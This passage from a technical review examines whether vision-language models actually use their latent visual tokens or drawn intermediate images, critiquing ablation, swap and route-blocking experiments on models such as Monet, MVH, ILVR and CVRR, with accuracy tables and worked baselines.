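| CapImagine | 17,000 | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 54.8 |

CapImagine beats Monet on all four benchmarks, but the descriptions account for only part of its lead. They add about three points to the placeholder model's score on V*, nothing on HR-Bench-4K, and 1.3 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where filtering the data adds 7.4. The placeholder models also do about as well as Monet on the full data and better on the filtered data, which is further evidence that Monet's latents contribute little to accuracy.

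CapImagine scored 54.8% on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Li and colleagues measured 46.9% for Monet, but Wang and colleagues had reported 55.5% for the same model, so whether CapImagine is more accurate depends on which Monet figure is right.

Li and colleagues also altered CapImagine's written descriptions, and its accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. They conclude that the text has a much stronger causal influence than latents do. But they had a language model rewrite CapImagine's reasoning so that it led to a wrong answer, whereas they gave Monet and Mirage latents that did not favour any answer. A contradictory signal can cause wrong answers even when removing the signal would not, as in the earlier worked example with two paths.

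A fair comparison would apply the same kind of change to text descriptions and latents. Researchers could replace the text with a description of an unrelated picture and check whether the model stays accurate. They could also edit a photograph so that a red scarf becomes blue, compute oracle latents from the edited version, and insert them while the model is given the original. If the model then answered "blue" when asked the scarf's color, its answer would depend on what the latents contain.

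## Separating the contents of latent tokens from their markers and format

If a model is just as accurate when its latent tokens have the wrong contents, any benefit from the tokens must come from something other than their contents. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the source by changing the parts of a latent block one at a time. They conclude that much of the benefit comes from the markers around the latents and the format of the block. Their experiments give good evidence that the contents matter little for accuracy, but weaker evidence that the markers and format account for the benefit.

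### Slots, markers and format

Guo and colleagues call the positions between the start and end markers slots, and they separate three components of a latent block:

- **Slot contents** are the values of the latent vectors.
- **Boundary markers** are the start and end markers themselves.
- **Format** is whether the response contains a block, where the block is and how long it is.

They tested six models on V*, both versions of HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld-Lite. The models were the supervised and reinforcement-learning versions of Monet, the models from ILVR's two training stages, and two versions of a new model, MVH (Mesoscale Visual Hypotheses). ILVR's second stage relaxes the target of matching image features.

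### A model designed to favour visual memory

Guo and colleagues built MVH to be as favorable a test as possible of the view that slots store visual evidence. In supervised training, each of the 20 slots in its block has a visual target. Ten targets cover the whole picture: one is the average of all its features, and nine are the averages over the cells of a 3 × 3 grid. The other ten are features that receive much attention in the image encoder and match the question, each mixed with related features from elsewhere in the picture.

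MVH's slots respond to the input. Slots for different examples have an average cosine similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet. However, an appendix also describes the slots of ILVR's first stage as strongly varied. MVH was also the most accurate of the three methods.

The test was less favourable than this design suggests, because the models generated only 8 slots per block in the main evaluations and MVH's training put the ten whole-picture targets first. The supervised version's slots therefore correspond to coarse averages of the picture, and the models never generated the question-relevant ones. But generating all 20 slots changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the missing slots would probably not have raised it.

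### Replacing the contents and removing the block

In the first of four tests, Guo and colleagues replaced the slot contents with zeros, random noise or a fixed vector for each position. In other runs, they removed the whole block by preventing the model from producing the markers, or set the markers' vectors to zero. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points. The drop in accuracy from removing the block is derived from two other differences that they report.

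| Model | Accuracy | Contents replaced | Block removed | Markers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH SFT | 67.8 | −1.3 | −8.8 | −58.5 |
| MVH RL | 69.7 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −37.8 |
| ILVR stage 1 | 66.6 | −0.3 | −12.9 | −65.1 |
| ILVR stage 2 | 67.0 | −0.6 | −11.4 | −0.1 |
| Monet SFT | 66.5 | −2.7 | −5.7 | +0.2 |
| Monet RL | 67.6 | −2.4 | −0.8 | −1.9 |

Replacing the latent tokens' contents lowered average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. In three further models (LVR and both stages of Mirage), the loss was at most 0.3 points.

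The 2.7-point loss for the supervised version of Monet is not negligible. It appeared on all four benchmarks and exceeds Monet's 0.7-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning, which scores 65.8%. The model may have done worse because the vectors were unfamiliar, not because information was missing, since Viveiros and colleagues found that noise and zeros hurt this model more than latents from an unrelated picture did.

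### Keeping only the markers

For the second test, Guo and colleagues used questions that a model answered correctly in normal operation but wrongly without the latent block. They had the model produce the two markers with nothing between them. Depending on the benchmark, the supervised version of MVH still answered 78–100% of these questions correctly, its RL version 91–100%, ILVR's first stage 100% and its second stage 83–100%.

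The supervised version of Monet kept only 45–90%. Its RL version kept 0–62%, but this range is hardly informative because two of the benchmarks contributed just two questions each.

The slots are therefore rarely necessary for the answers that MVH and ILVR gain. Viveiros and colleagues found that ILVR became much less accurate on V* without latents, but they tested a different version of the model from Guo and colleagues, who trained their own on Monet's data. Guo and colleagues' version scored 80.6% on V* with its latents, compared with 63% for the one Viveiros and colleagues tested.

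Comparing a model with itself after removing the block also exaggerates what the block contributes. Without the block, the supervised version of MVH scores about 59%, below both ordinary fine-tuning and the original VLM (63.5%). Training evidently made the model depend on producing a block, and much of the accuracy that the markers recover was lost because of that training. With the block, the model scores only 2.0 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

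The RL version of MVH is slightly more accurate on average without the latent block. It answers some questions correctly only with latents, so there must be others it answers correctly only without them. Its 2.8-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning must therefore come from the model's weights, not from using latents when it answers.

### Supplying slots without the image

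If slots store visual evidence, they should help when the image is missing. For the third test, Guo and colleagues saved the slots that a model generated with the image present, blanked the image and inserted the saved slots. On V*, the supervised version of MVH had an accuracy of 0.845 with the image, 0.228 with neither image nor slots, and 0.276 with the saved slots. The slots therefore recovered

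(0.276 − 0.228) / (0.845 − 0.228) = 0.048 / 0.617 = 7.8%

of the accuracy lost by blanking the image.

This estimate compares 16 correct answers out of 58 with the slots to 13 out of 57 without them. The 95% confidence interval runs from −15.2% to 28.6%, and Guo and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence. Part of the small gain could come from the format, because the run without slots had no latent block.

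The score without the image, 22.8%, is suspiciously low. *V* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that random guessing scores 36.0% overall and 26.7% on the question type that is harder to guess. The blank image may therefore have disrupted the model's answers as well as removing information. If so, the inserted slots would also have had to offset that disruption.

### Swapping slots between questions

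The fourth test avoided the unnatural vectors of the first test by using slot states from real runs. Guo and colleagues forced each model to produce a block, saved the slot states from this donor run at layer 5, 14 or 27, and inserted them at the same layer in a run on another question. Across the four benchmarks, the models chose the donor's answer letter in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, which Guo and colleagues stress is below the 25% expected by chance.

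However, 25% is the wrong baseline. Rates this low are only possible if the donor's letter differs from the target's correct answer. A model that ignores the swap will then choose the donor's letter only when it makes that particular mistake. With four options and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, this happens at a rate of

(1 − accuracy) / 3.

The proper comparison is how often each model chooses the same letter without a swap. The paper does not report this rate, but its accuracy figures allow two rough estimates. One uses accuracy on 57 V* questions with a forced block, and the other uses ordinary accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks.

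| Model | Donor's letter chosen after swap | Expected without transfer (V*) | Expected without transfer (four benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVH SFT | 7.7% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| MVH RL | 9.2% | 5.3% | 10.1% |
| ILVR stage 1 | 5.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| ILVR stage 2 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| Monet SFT | 11.0% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Monet RL | 12.7% | 15.2% | 10.8% |

The observed rates do not consistently exceed these estimates, so the conclusion that little transfers is still plausible. But a rate below 25% is not evidence for that conclusion, because a model with 84.2% accuracy would have a rate just under 25% even if it copied the donor's answer in a fifth of all runs.

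The measure would also miss most of what a visual memory could transfer. Suppose the donor's slots represent a red scarf, and "red" was option B in the donor's question. If the target question asks where a dog is standing, information about the scarf gives the model no reason to choose B. The same problem affects the control that Guo and colleagues consider especially favourable to visual memory, in which both runs use the same picture but ask different questions.

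The effect of a swap on accuracy is more informative. On the 57 V* questions, swapping in slots from other examples changed the number of correct answers by at most one in MVH and at most five in the RL version of Monet. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* reports a similar result for UniVLR, whose accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points when its latents were replaced with latents from a blank image, latents from an example with a different answer, or noise.

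### Why zeroing the markers is so damaging

Setting the markers to zero lowered accuracy by up to 65.1 points, far more than any change to the slots did. This drop overstates the markers' contribution because zeroing them also disrupts generation. With zeroed markers, MVH and the first stage of ILVR opened one latent block after another in at least 97% of runs on V*. The supervised version of MVH produced 300 times as many blocks as usual. In that model, removing the block lowered accuracy by 8.8 points and zeroing the markers lowered it by 58.5, so about 50 points came from the disruption.

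How strongly a model depends on its markers varies with its training. Zeroing the markers lowered scores by 58.5 points in the supervised version of MVH, 65.1 in ILVR's first stage, 62.6 in Mirage's first stage and 21.7 in LVR, all of which learn to match visual features directly. Scores fell by at most 0.2 points in the second stages of ILVR and Mirage, and by at most 1.9 points in Monet, which learns from a teacher's hidden states.

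Guo and colleagues suggest that direct visual targets teach a model to use the markers as a switch between writing text and generating visual vectors. The best evidence for this is how ILVR and Mirage each change between stages, because stages of the same model have more of their method in common than different models do.

Another experiment indicates that the slots can help the model respond properly even if their exact contents do not matter. When Guo and colleagues replaced MVH's learned markers with unused special tokens and left out the slots, accuracy on 57 V* questions fell from 79% to almost zero. Putting slots between the substitute markers restored much of the lost accuracy.

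### Attention while generating latents

Latent blocks might also help by changing how the model attends to the image. Guo and colleagues measured the entropy of attention to the image tokens, which is lower when attention is concentrated on fewer of them. In MVH and ILVR, entropy was lower at latent positions than at answer positions, with the largest gaps (1.90 to 2.43) in layers 25 to 27. If the calculation uses natural logarithms, a gap of 2 means attention covers about a seventh as many tokens. In Monet, the gap stayed below 1.0.

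To test whether this focus affects answers, they took V* questions that three of the models answered correctly only with latents. They removed the latent tokens and made the answer tokens distribute their attention over the image as the latent tokens had. This corrected 36–47% of the answers. Focusing attention just as narrowly on random locations corrected 33–42%, and the difference between the two was within the margin of error for every model. Focusing on the correct region corrected 49–60%.

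The result for random locations suggests that much of the recovery depends little on which locations are used. The test included only questions that the model got wrong without latents, so any disturbance that changes its answers will correct some of them. On four-option questions, switching at random to one of the other three options would correct a third.

### Pause and filler tokens

Slots with meaningless contents could also help by giving the model more room to compute, since each extra position adds states in which it can process the picture and question before it answers. Replacing a slot's input with zeros does not prevent this, because later layers can still bring information from the image tokens into that position.

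Text models can benefit from extra positions in this way. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) inserted copies of a learned pause token before the answer. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with pause tokens in both pretraining and fine-tuning improved on eight of nine tasks, including by 18 points on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD. Adding the tokens only in fine-tuning gave mixed results. That case is closer to latent visual models, whose developers usually add latents to an already pretrained VLM.

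Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed how a model can use meaningless tokens for a specific computation. Their small model had to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, with each digit added modulo 10. For lists of 12 items, it scored 100% with a row of dots before the answer and 66%, close to chance, without them. In one possible solution, the model adds one pair of items at each dot, and the next layer checks whether a third item completes the sum. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions with steps that it could carry out in parallel.

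Large models can now benefit from filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model answered without written reasoning. Counting to 300 and Latin placeholder text worked equally well as filler.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested whether filler positions carry information that affects the answer in *Reading Between the Dots*. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", followed by 100 dots. They paired each question with a second one that had a different fact but the same number to add, and copied the attention keys and values stored at the dots from the second question's run into the first's. The second question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's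 candidates, and the model gave it in 13% of cases.

This rate is almost the same as the 12.7% for the RL version of Monet, but it is much stronger evidence of transfer because a model rarely produces another question's exact sum by mistake but often picks a particular wrong letter on a multiple-choice test. Brauer and colleagues also report the donor answer's rank before the transplant, a baseline that the swap test on latent visual tokens lacks.

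Extra computation in the slots is unlikely to explain most of MVH's gains. Varying the number of slots from 4 to 20 changed MVH's average accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and it kept most of the answers it gained from the block when only the markers remained.

*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) argues that its model's visual tokens do more than pause tokens because they depend on the image. The tokens for an image overlap more with those for a slightly altered version than with those for an unrelated image. But this does not show that the model's answer depends on what the tokens contain. MVH's slots also vary with the input, yet replacing their contents hardly affects its accuracy.

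The contents of latent tokens may matter more under different training. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao et al., 2026) trained a model, ReaLVR, to keep relevant visual evidence in the latents it generates itself. Replacing the eight latents that received the most attention from the answer, while holding other states fixed, lowered the probability of the correct answer by 11 percentage points in ReaLVR and 4 in LVR. The drop in LVR suggests that the contents of latents can influence an answer's probability even in a model whose accuracy barely changes when they are replaced.

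## Models in which the answer has to pass through the latent states

Released models mostly keep their accuracy when researchers replace the contents of their latent tokens, because the answer can draw on the image tokens instead. Several groups have tried to change this by training models on tasks where the latents supply something new, optimising latents separately for each question, or cutting the other routes from the picture to the answer. These methods can make answers depend on latent states, but there is less evidence that the states do any visual reasoning.

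### Why training leaves latents unused

The usual training loss rewards a model for using its latents only if they make the correct text more likely. With y for the correct text, x for the picture and question, and z for the latents, the possible gain is

gain = average of [log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x)].

Suppose the question asks for the colour of a scarf, and the oracle latents come from a crop of the scarf. To use hypothetical numbers, if the model gives "red" a probability of 0.80 from the picture alone and 0.81 with the latents, the gain in natural log probability is about 0.012. If something covered the scarf in the picture, the latents might raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.80, a gain of 0.98. Training on crops does little to make a model use its latents because a crop shows what the model can already see in the picture.

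An image of a rotated shape adds no information to the original picture, but the model may be unable to work out the rotated shape from its image tokens. Latents should therefore be more useful in training when they hold the result of a step that is hard for the model.

### Using latents and producing them

Viveiros and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining LanteRn on two kinds of data. For the first, they masked the relevant region of each picture but still computed the oracle latents from the original region. The model answered 75% of held-out questions correctly with oracle latents, compared with 61% when the latents came from an unrelated picture and 59% with noise or zeros. A version trained with meaningless placeholders also scored 59%. On unmasked pictures, accuracy had been 78% to 80% in all of these conditions.

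LanteRn can therefore learn to use latents when it can't answer without them. But testing it on masked pictures doesn't measure whether it can produce useful latents, because the missing region is not in its input. The task also requires no visual reasoning beyond what the original question required, because the latents only restore the hidden evidence.

The other dataset comes closer to reasoning. Each problem shows two Tetris-like shapes, A and B, where B is A rotated. The model has to apply the same rotation to a third shape, C, and choose the result from four options. Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn on 4,000 problems and tested it on 400.

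| Latents at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle latents | 86% |
| The model's own latents | 33% |
| Latents from another problem's intermediate image | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Placeholders (a separately trained model) | 34% |
| Chance | 25% |

The gap between 86% and 33% shows that the model has learned to use latents but not to produce good ones. Its own latents are no more helpful than meaningless placeholders and carry no detectable trace of the right image. The correct oracle latents were among the ten most similar to the model's own in 2.2% of problems, compared with 2.4% by chance.

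In the sample problem that Viveiros and colleagues print, shape C is named "Y5", the rotation is 270°, and the intermediate image is labelled "Y5_270". The intermediate image therefore appears to show the correct option without its colour, because the program that generated the data had already rotated C. To reach 86% with the oracle latents, the model would only have to match this shape to one of the four options.

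The sample question also states the rotation in words, so the model doesn't have to infer it from A and B. The only visual reasoning left is to rotate C, and the model's own latents fail at this step. *CALR* (2026) draws the same distinction, requiring both that the answer relies on the latents and that the latents develop the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

### Latents that improve while the answer relies on them less

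Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, argue that useful latents, which they call "silenced visual latents", can emerge in training but that the answer loss then suppresses their effect. They followed a model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a loss like LVR's, which rewards both correct answers and latents that resemble the relevant image region.

Over 2,500 training steps, the latents grew more similar to their targets, but accuracy fluctuated and was no higher at the end than after 500 steps. Attention shifted from the latents to the image tokens. The first latent's state also increasingly predicted the marker that closes the block, as if the latents were only a transition to the answer. Halving the weight of the answer loss weakened this tendency and raised accuracy at 500 steps.

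To test whether the improved latents were useful, Zhang and colleagues took them from successive checkpoints and inserted them into the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no latent training. The original model was more accurate with latents from later checkpoints. The researchers conclude that better latents help reasoning but that joint training hides the benefit.

This result may also arise simply because training makes the latents disrupt the original model less. LVR's targets are image tokens, which the original model already handles well, and training makes the latents more like them. Donating latents from the same checkpoint but a different picture would test this explanation, because those latents would have the same general form but the wrong contents. This control is also useful because Viveiros and colleagues found only a weak match between LVR's latents and the correct regions.

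*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that gradually replace written reasoning steps with latent ones. Accuracy can rise during training while the model's predictions become less sensitive to changes in the reasoning path they should follow. This sensitivity declines when the reasoning becomes fully latent, and delaying that transition delays the decline.

### Optimising latents for each question

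Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict between the two losses by leaving the model's weights unchanged. They reserved four latent positions before the answer in the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B and optimised the vectors in those positions separately for every question.

1. They rank the image tokens by how much attention they receive from the question. Over five steps, they move each latent closer to two highly ranked image tokens and away from four low-ranked ones. Each latent has its own set of tokens, which keeps the latents from becoming identical.
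2. Over 15 more steps, they add random noise to the latents and shift them in directions that earn a higher reward.
3. The model answers with the best latents found.

Neither stage uses the correct answer. The reward depends on the entropy E of the model's predictions at each of the K latent positions, which is lower when the predictions are more confident:

reward = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ max(0, Eₖ − Eₖ₊₁).

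Zhang and colleagues intend this reward to make the model steadily more confident from one latent to the next, but the reward can be higher when confidence fluctuates. If the entropy falls evenly from 2 to 0 over four positions, the reward is 2/3. If it goes 2, 0, 2, 0, the reward is 4/3. The formula counts both falls and ignores the rise between them, so a high reward is not evidence of step-by-step progress.

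Accuracy on MMVP rose from 68.7% to 72.0% after the first stage and 73.0% after the second. On HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions, it rose from 65.4% to 66.3% and then 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues then removed the latents, added strong noise to them, or swapped them for latents from another question. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Removed | Noise | Swapped |
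|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | MMVP | 69.0% | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen with optimised latents | MMVP | 73.0% | −4.3 | −5.7 | −7.0 |
| LVR | HallusionBench | 66.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen with optimised latents | HallusionBench | 67.3% | −1.9 | −3.5 | −5.3 |

Removing the optimised latents returns Qwen to exactly its ordinary accuracy on both benchmarks, so the removal column shows only the gain from adding them. Swapping in latents from another question is more informative. On MMVP, the swap lowers accuracy to 66.0%, below the 68.7% Qwen scores without latents, and it reduces accuracy more than noise does. Latents from the wrong question evidently mislead the model, so its answers depend on what the latents contain.

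But these results are only weak evidence about how either original model reasons. The experiment never optimises latents inside LVR, which has different weights, so it doesn't show that LVR's own latents hold a suppressed ability. The ordinary Qwen produces no latents when it answers a question, so the optimised ones show what can influence it, not how it normally works. The same caution applies to directions that DAS finds by searching for an effect.

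The optimised latents may help mainly by repeating the relevant parts of the picture just before the answer, rather than by adding a new reasoning step. The first stage, which accounts for most of the gain on MMVP, pulls them towards image tokens that the question already attends to. Copying the same image tokens into the latent positions without optimisation would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

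### Hiding the image during training

Another approach is to block the direct route from the image to the answer during training and reopen it later. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, add 16 latent tokens after the question in their model, LIVR. The model learns a fixed starting vector for each token instead of generating the tokens one by one, and the tokens take in information from the image and question as they pass through the layers.

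For the first four epochs of training, neither the question nor the answer can attend to the image tokens, so all visual information has to pass through the latents. The model then trains with normal attention for six epochs. Blocking only the answer's access to the image gave 77.9% on a localisation task, compared with 83.6% for the full method. When only the answer is blocked, image information can still reach it through the question's words, as in the text-mediated pathway of ordinary VLMs.

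An experiment compared LIVR, built on Qwen3-VL-4B, with a version that had the same extra tokens but no blocking. The task was to choose the better of two bounding boxes around an object.

| Condition at test time | Trained with blocking | Trained without blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Latents removed | 76.2% | 79.5% |
| Image accessible only through the latents | 70.5% | 43.4% |

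This is evidence that the finished model depends on the latents even though it still has access to the picture. The version without blocking is a useful control because it also had 16 extra tokens from the start and lost no accuracy when they were removed. But the effects are small. The percentages are based on 122 questions, so LIVR answered nine fewer correctly without the latents, and its advantage over the control with them was five questions. Without the latents, LIVR did worse than the control, which suggests that blocking made it rely on them for information it could otherwise have taken from the image. Swapping in latents from another picture would test more directly whether the loss comes from their contents.

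In *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) also block the answer's direct access to the image and question, increasingly often during the final training phase. They train the latents to predict where the relevant regions are and what they contain. Removing the blocking reduced accuracy more than any other change they tried and made the latents much more similar to one another. This shows that blocking helps in training, but not that the finished model still needs its latents once it has full access to the image.

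Another approach leaves the direct route open and penalises the model for ignoring its latents. *Mental Imagery That Matters* does this by comparing the model's predictions with and without the preceding latents and rewarding a larger difference. This reward alone does not require the latents to contain anything about the image, because a fixed vector that changed the predictions in the same way for every image would also raise it.

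### Removing every other route

The strictest version of this idea is Causal Visual Recurrent Reasoning (CVRR), which Park, Jung and Kang present in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*. CVRR keeps the other routes closed both during training and when the model answers. Unusually, its latent states are the states of the question's tokens partway through the model.

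To decide where to begin, Park and colleagues patched image tokens between runs with the same question but different pictures. They looked for the last layer before the image tokens' influence on the answer began a sustained decline. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this was layer 20 of 28. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) likewise find that visual tokens have most of their influence in intermediate layers and very little in the final ones.

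CVRR then works as follows.

1. The picture and question pass through the first 21 layers as usual. The question's states become the starting state h₁, and the image tokens' states, v, stay fixed from here on.
2. The model runs layer 21 again, with a small trained adapter, on the question's states together with v. This lets the question re-read the image and gives a proposed new state h̃.
3. The new state is the average of the old state and the proposed one: hₜ = ½hₜ₋₁ + ½h̃ₜ. The model does this three times, ending with h₄.
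4. It discards the image tokens and everything else it stored from processing the picture. The remaining layers, whose weights do not change, answer from h₄. For the lower layers, the answer can use only stored states from a run on the question without the picture.

All image information therefore has to reach the answer through h₄. This restricts the route more than the amount of information, since h₄ contains a full-sized vector for every question token.

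With this restriction, CVRR scored 81.2% on V*, compared with 79.6% for the unmodified Qwen. Park and colleagues retrained six other latent reasoning models, including LVR and Monet, under the same restriction, and they scored only 35.6% to 39.8%. A frozen Qwen that processed the question without the image also scored 35.6%, so the six models were barely using the image under the restriction.

The comparison mostly shows the value of CVRR's starting state. When Park and colleagues retrained CVRR with a starting state computed without the image, it scored 37.2%, although it could still re-read the image at every step. A few latents can carry visual information, despite the poor results of the other six models. LIVR correctly answered 70.5% of its localisation questions when it could access the image only through 16 latent tokens, though the questions used an easier two-option format.

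### Necessity by construction

Replacing a released model's latents can show whether its answers depend on them. In CVRR, the answers depend on the latents by design. Swapping h₄ for the state from another example with a different answer lowered accuracy on V* from 81.2% to 14.0%, and replacing it with noise lowered it to 35.6%. These results confirm that the answer cannot bypass the latents, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They are not evidence that ordinary VLMs reason in this way.

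The result of one control is even more predictable. MMVP consists of 150 pairs of similar pictures, and the same question has a different correct answer for each picture in a pair. Park and colleagues kept the question fixed and replaced h₄ with the state from the other picture, which lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%. They interpret this as evidence that predictions follow the image information in the state.

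But after the swap, everything that affects the answer is the same as in the other picture's run, so the model must give the same answer as in that run. That answer is right for the other picture 73.3% of the time, and with two options, it is then wrong for this one. Accuracy after the swap must therefore be 100 − 73.3 = 26.7%, which is the reported figure.

Swapping the state lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on V* by only 7.3 points, compared with 57.1 for InternVL3-9B. Gemma scored 40.3% before the swap, close to the 36% expected from random guessing, so there was little visual accuracy for the swap to remove. Park and colleagues suggest instead that models differ in how strongly they rely on the recurrent state, but that state is the only visual route in both models.

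Testing the steps before h₄ is more informative because the design does not determine the result. Park and colleagues combined the starting state from one picture with the image tokens from another, then ran the recurrence. Correct image tokens moved answers towards the right option when the starting state was wrong, and incorrect tokens moved answers away from it when the starting state was right. Each effect was 14.8 points larger than when the question could not attend to the image, so the re-reading steps do change the answer.

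### What the recurrent steps add

A state that is necessary for the answer may still only carry information that earlier layers worked out. In CVRR, much of it does. Because of the residual stream, h̃ₜ equals hₜ₋₁ plus some change Δₜ. Averaging the two gives

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + ½Δₜ, and therefore h₄ = h₁ + ½(Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄).

The final state contains the starting state plus half of what each re-reading adds. The table compares versions of the model to show how much these additions matter. In the MMVP column, a pair counts as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly.

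| Version | V* | MMVP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen fine-tuned on the same data | 80.6% | 52.0% |
| Starting state only | 75.4% | 22.7% |
| One re-reading | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Three re-readings (CVRR) | 81.2% | 52.7% |
| Three re-readings without training the layer | 76.4% | 32.7% |
| Retrained without re-reading the image | 69.1% | 18.0% |

Park and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the model retrained without access to the image during recurrence lost 12.0 points on V* and 34.7 on MMVP pairs. These losses overstate what re-reading the image contributes, because recurrence without the image evidently does harm, lowering the model's score below that of the starting state alone. Full recurrence scores 5.8 points higher than the starting state on V* and 30.0 points higher on MMVP pairs.

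On V*, the path mostly carries visual information that the first 21 layers had already put into the question's states. On MMVP pairs, more than half of the final score depends on what happens afterwards. Recurrence may not account for all of that share, because the version with only the starting state was not trained for the restricted setup. Re-reading with an untrained layer added only 10.0 of the 30.0 points.

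There is also little evidence that a long sequence of steps matters. A model trained with one re-reading gained 28.0 points on MMVP pairs, compared with 30.0 for a model trained with three. The two extra re-readings added three correct pairs out of 150 on MMVP and five correct answers out of 191 on V*. Models trained with five and seven re-readings scored slightly lower on V* than the model with three, at 78.5% and 80.1%. Park and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences this small could be chance.

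The unmodified Qwen, whose answers can draw on the image at every layer, already scores 4.2 points above the starting state on V* and 24.6 points above it on MMVP pairs. Most of the gain from recurrence therefore makes up for accuracy lost by blocking the ordinary routes from image to answer. Compared with a Qwen fine-tuned on the same data, CVRR gets one more question right on V* and one more pair on MMVP. CVRR performs some computation on the required path, but there is little evidence that this computation goes beyond what the ordinary layers can do.

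The same holds for the questions closest to visual reasoning. On the V* questions about the relative position of two objects, recurrence raised accuracy from 69.7% to 79.0%, a larger gain than on questions about attributes such as colour, but the unmodified Qwen scored 80.3%. A task like the Tetris rotations would be a better test, because a model trained with placeholders instead of latents scored only 34% on it. If CVRR's starting state scored no higher than that but its final state scored much higher, and ordinary fine-tuning did not match that score, the recurrent steps would have computed something new.

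## Whether models use the images they draw while reasoning

Some models draw a picture partway through a problem instead of generating latent tokens. Anyone can look at the picture, but it is not necessarily a record of how the model reasoned. The original image usually stays available, so the model can answer without using the drawing, just as it can answer without using latent tokens. Recent experiments also show that a wrong picture can lower accuracy even when a correct one does not raise it.

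### Models that generate both text and images

A unified multimodal model generates both text and images. *How and What to Imagine?* (Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs. Janus encodes images separately for understanding and for generation, BAGEL joins an image encoder to a diffusion-based generator, and SenseNova-U1 works directly on pixels. The experiments below treat each finished picture as a single step, even though generating it may take many denoising steps.

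To reason with drawings, the model writes some text, draws a picture, takes the picture back as input and continues writing. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkMorph-SSL*, express the probability of the whole sequence as a product:

p(S₁, …, S_K | x) = ∏ₖ p(Sₖ | x, S₁, …, Sₖ₋₁)

Here x is the original image and question, and each Sₖ is a piece of text or a drawn image. Each piece can depend on x and all earlier pieces, so the answer can depend on the drawing, the text around it and the original image.

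Researchers can intervene on a drawing more easily than on a latent token. They can see whether it is right, replace it with a correct picture or one from another problem, or hide it from the part of the model that writes the answer. A common but less specific method, used in *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), compares direct answers with answers given after drawing. This measures the effect of the whole procedure, not just of the picture.

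Many systems described as "thinking with images" use a tool to crop the original image, or a separate program to mark something on it, instead of drawing. The model receives the resulting picture as a new input rather than computing it. A crop shows only what was already in the original, so the model's contribution is its choice of region. By contrast, a model that correctly draws a shape after rotation has worked out the result of the rotation. Replacing a tool's image can show that the answer depends on that image, but not that the model reasons by drawing.

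### Dependence without benefit

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, tested images from an outside renderer on 1,200 problems, ranging from geometry to 3D scenes and photographs. They removed problems that a model could usually solve from a written description of the image. Each model then worked under four conditions:

- **Text only.** The model reasons in words about the original image.
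- **Actions without rendering.** The model specifies visual actions, such as highlighting an object, but nothing carries them out.
- **Rendered actions.** An image editor carries out each action and returns the result.
- **Corrupted rendering.** The editor changes something relevant to the question, and the model receives no warning.

The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Text only | Actions without rendering | Rendered | Corrupted |
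|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Of the four models, only o3 did better with rendered images than with text alone, and by just 0.3 points, but corrupting the images lowered accuracy in all four. These results are compatible because the first measures benefit (the accuracy gained by adding a correct image) and the second measures dependence (how much the output changes when the image's contents change).

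A model's answer can depend heavily on an extra image even when that image has no benefit. For example, let d be the signal from the original image and z the signal from the extra image, each +1 if it favours the right answer and −1 if it favours the wrong one. The model answers correctly when d + 1.5z is positive. Suppose d = 1. With no extra image, z = 0 and the total is 1, so the answer is correct. A correct extra image raises the total to 2.5, which doesn't change the answer. A misleading one lowers it to −0.5, which makes the answer wrong.

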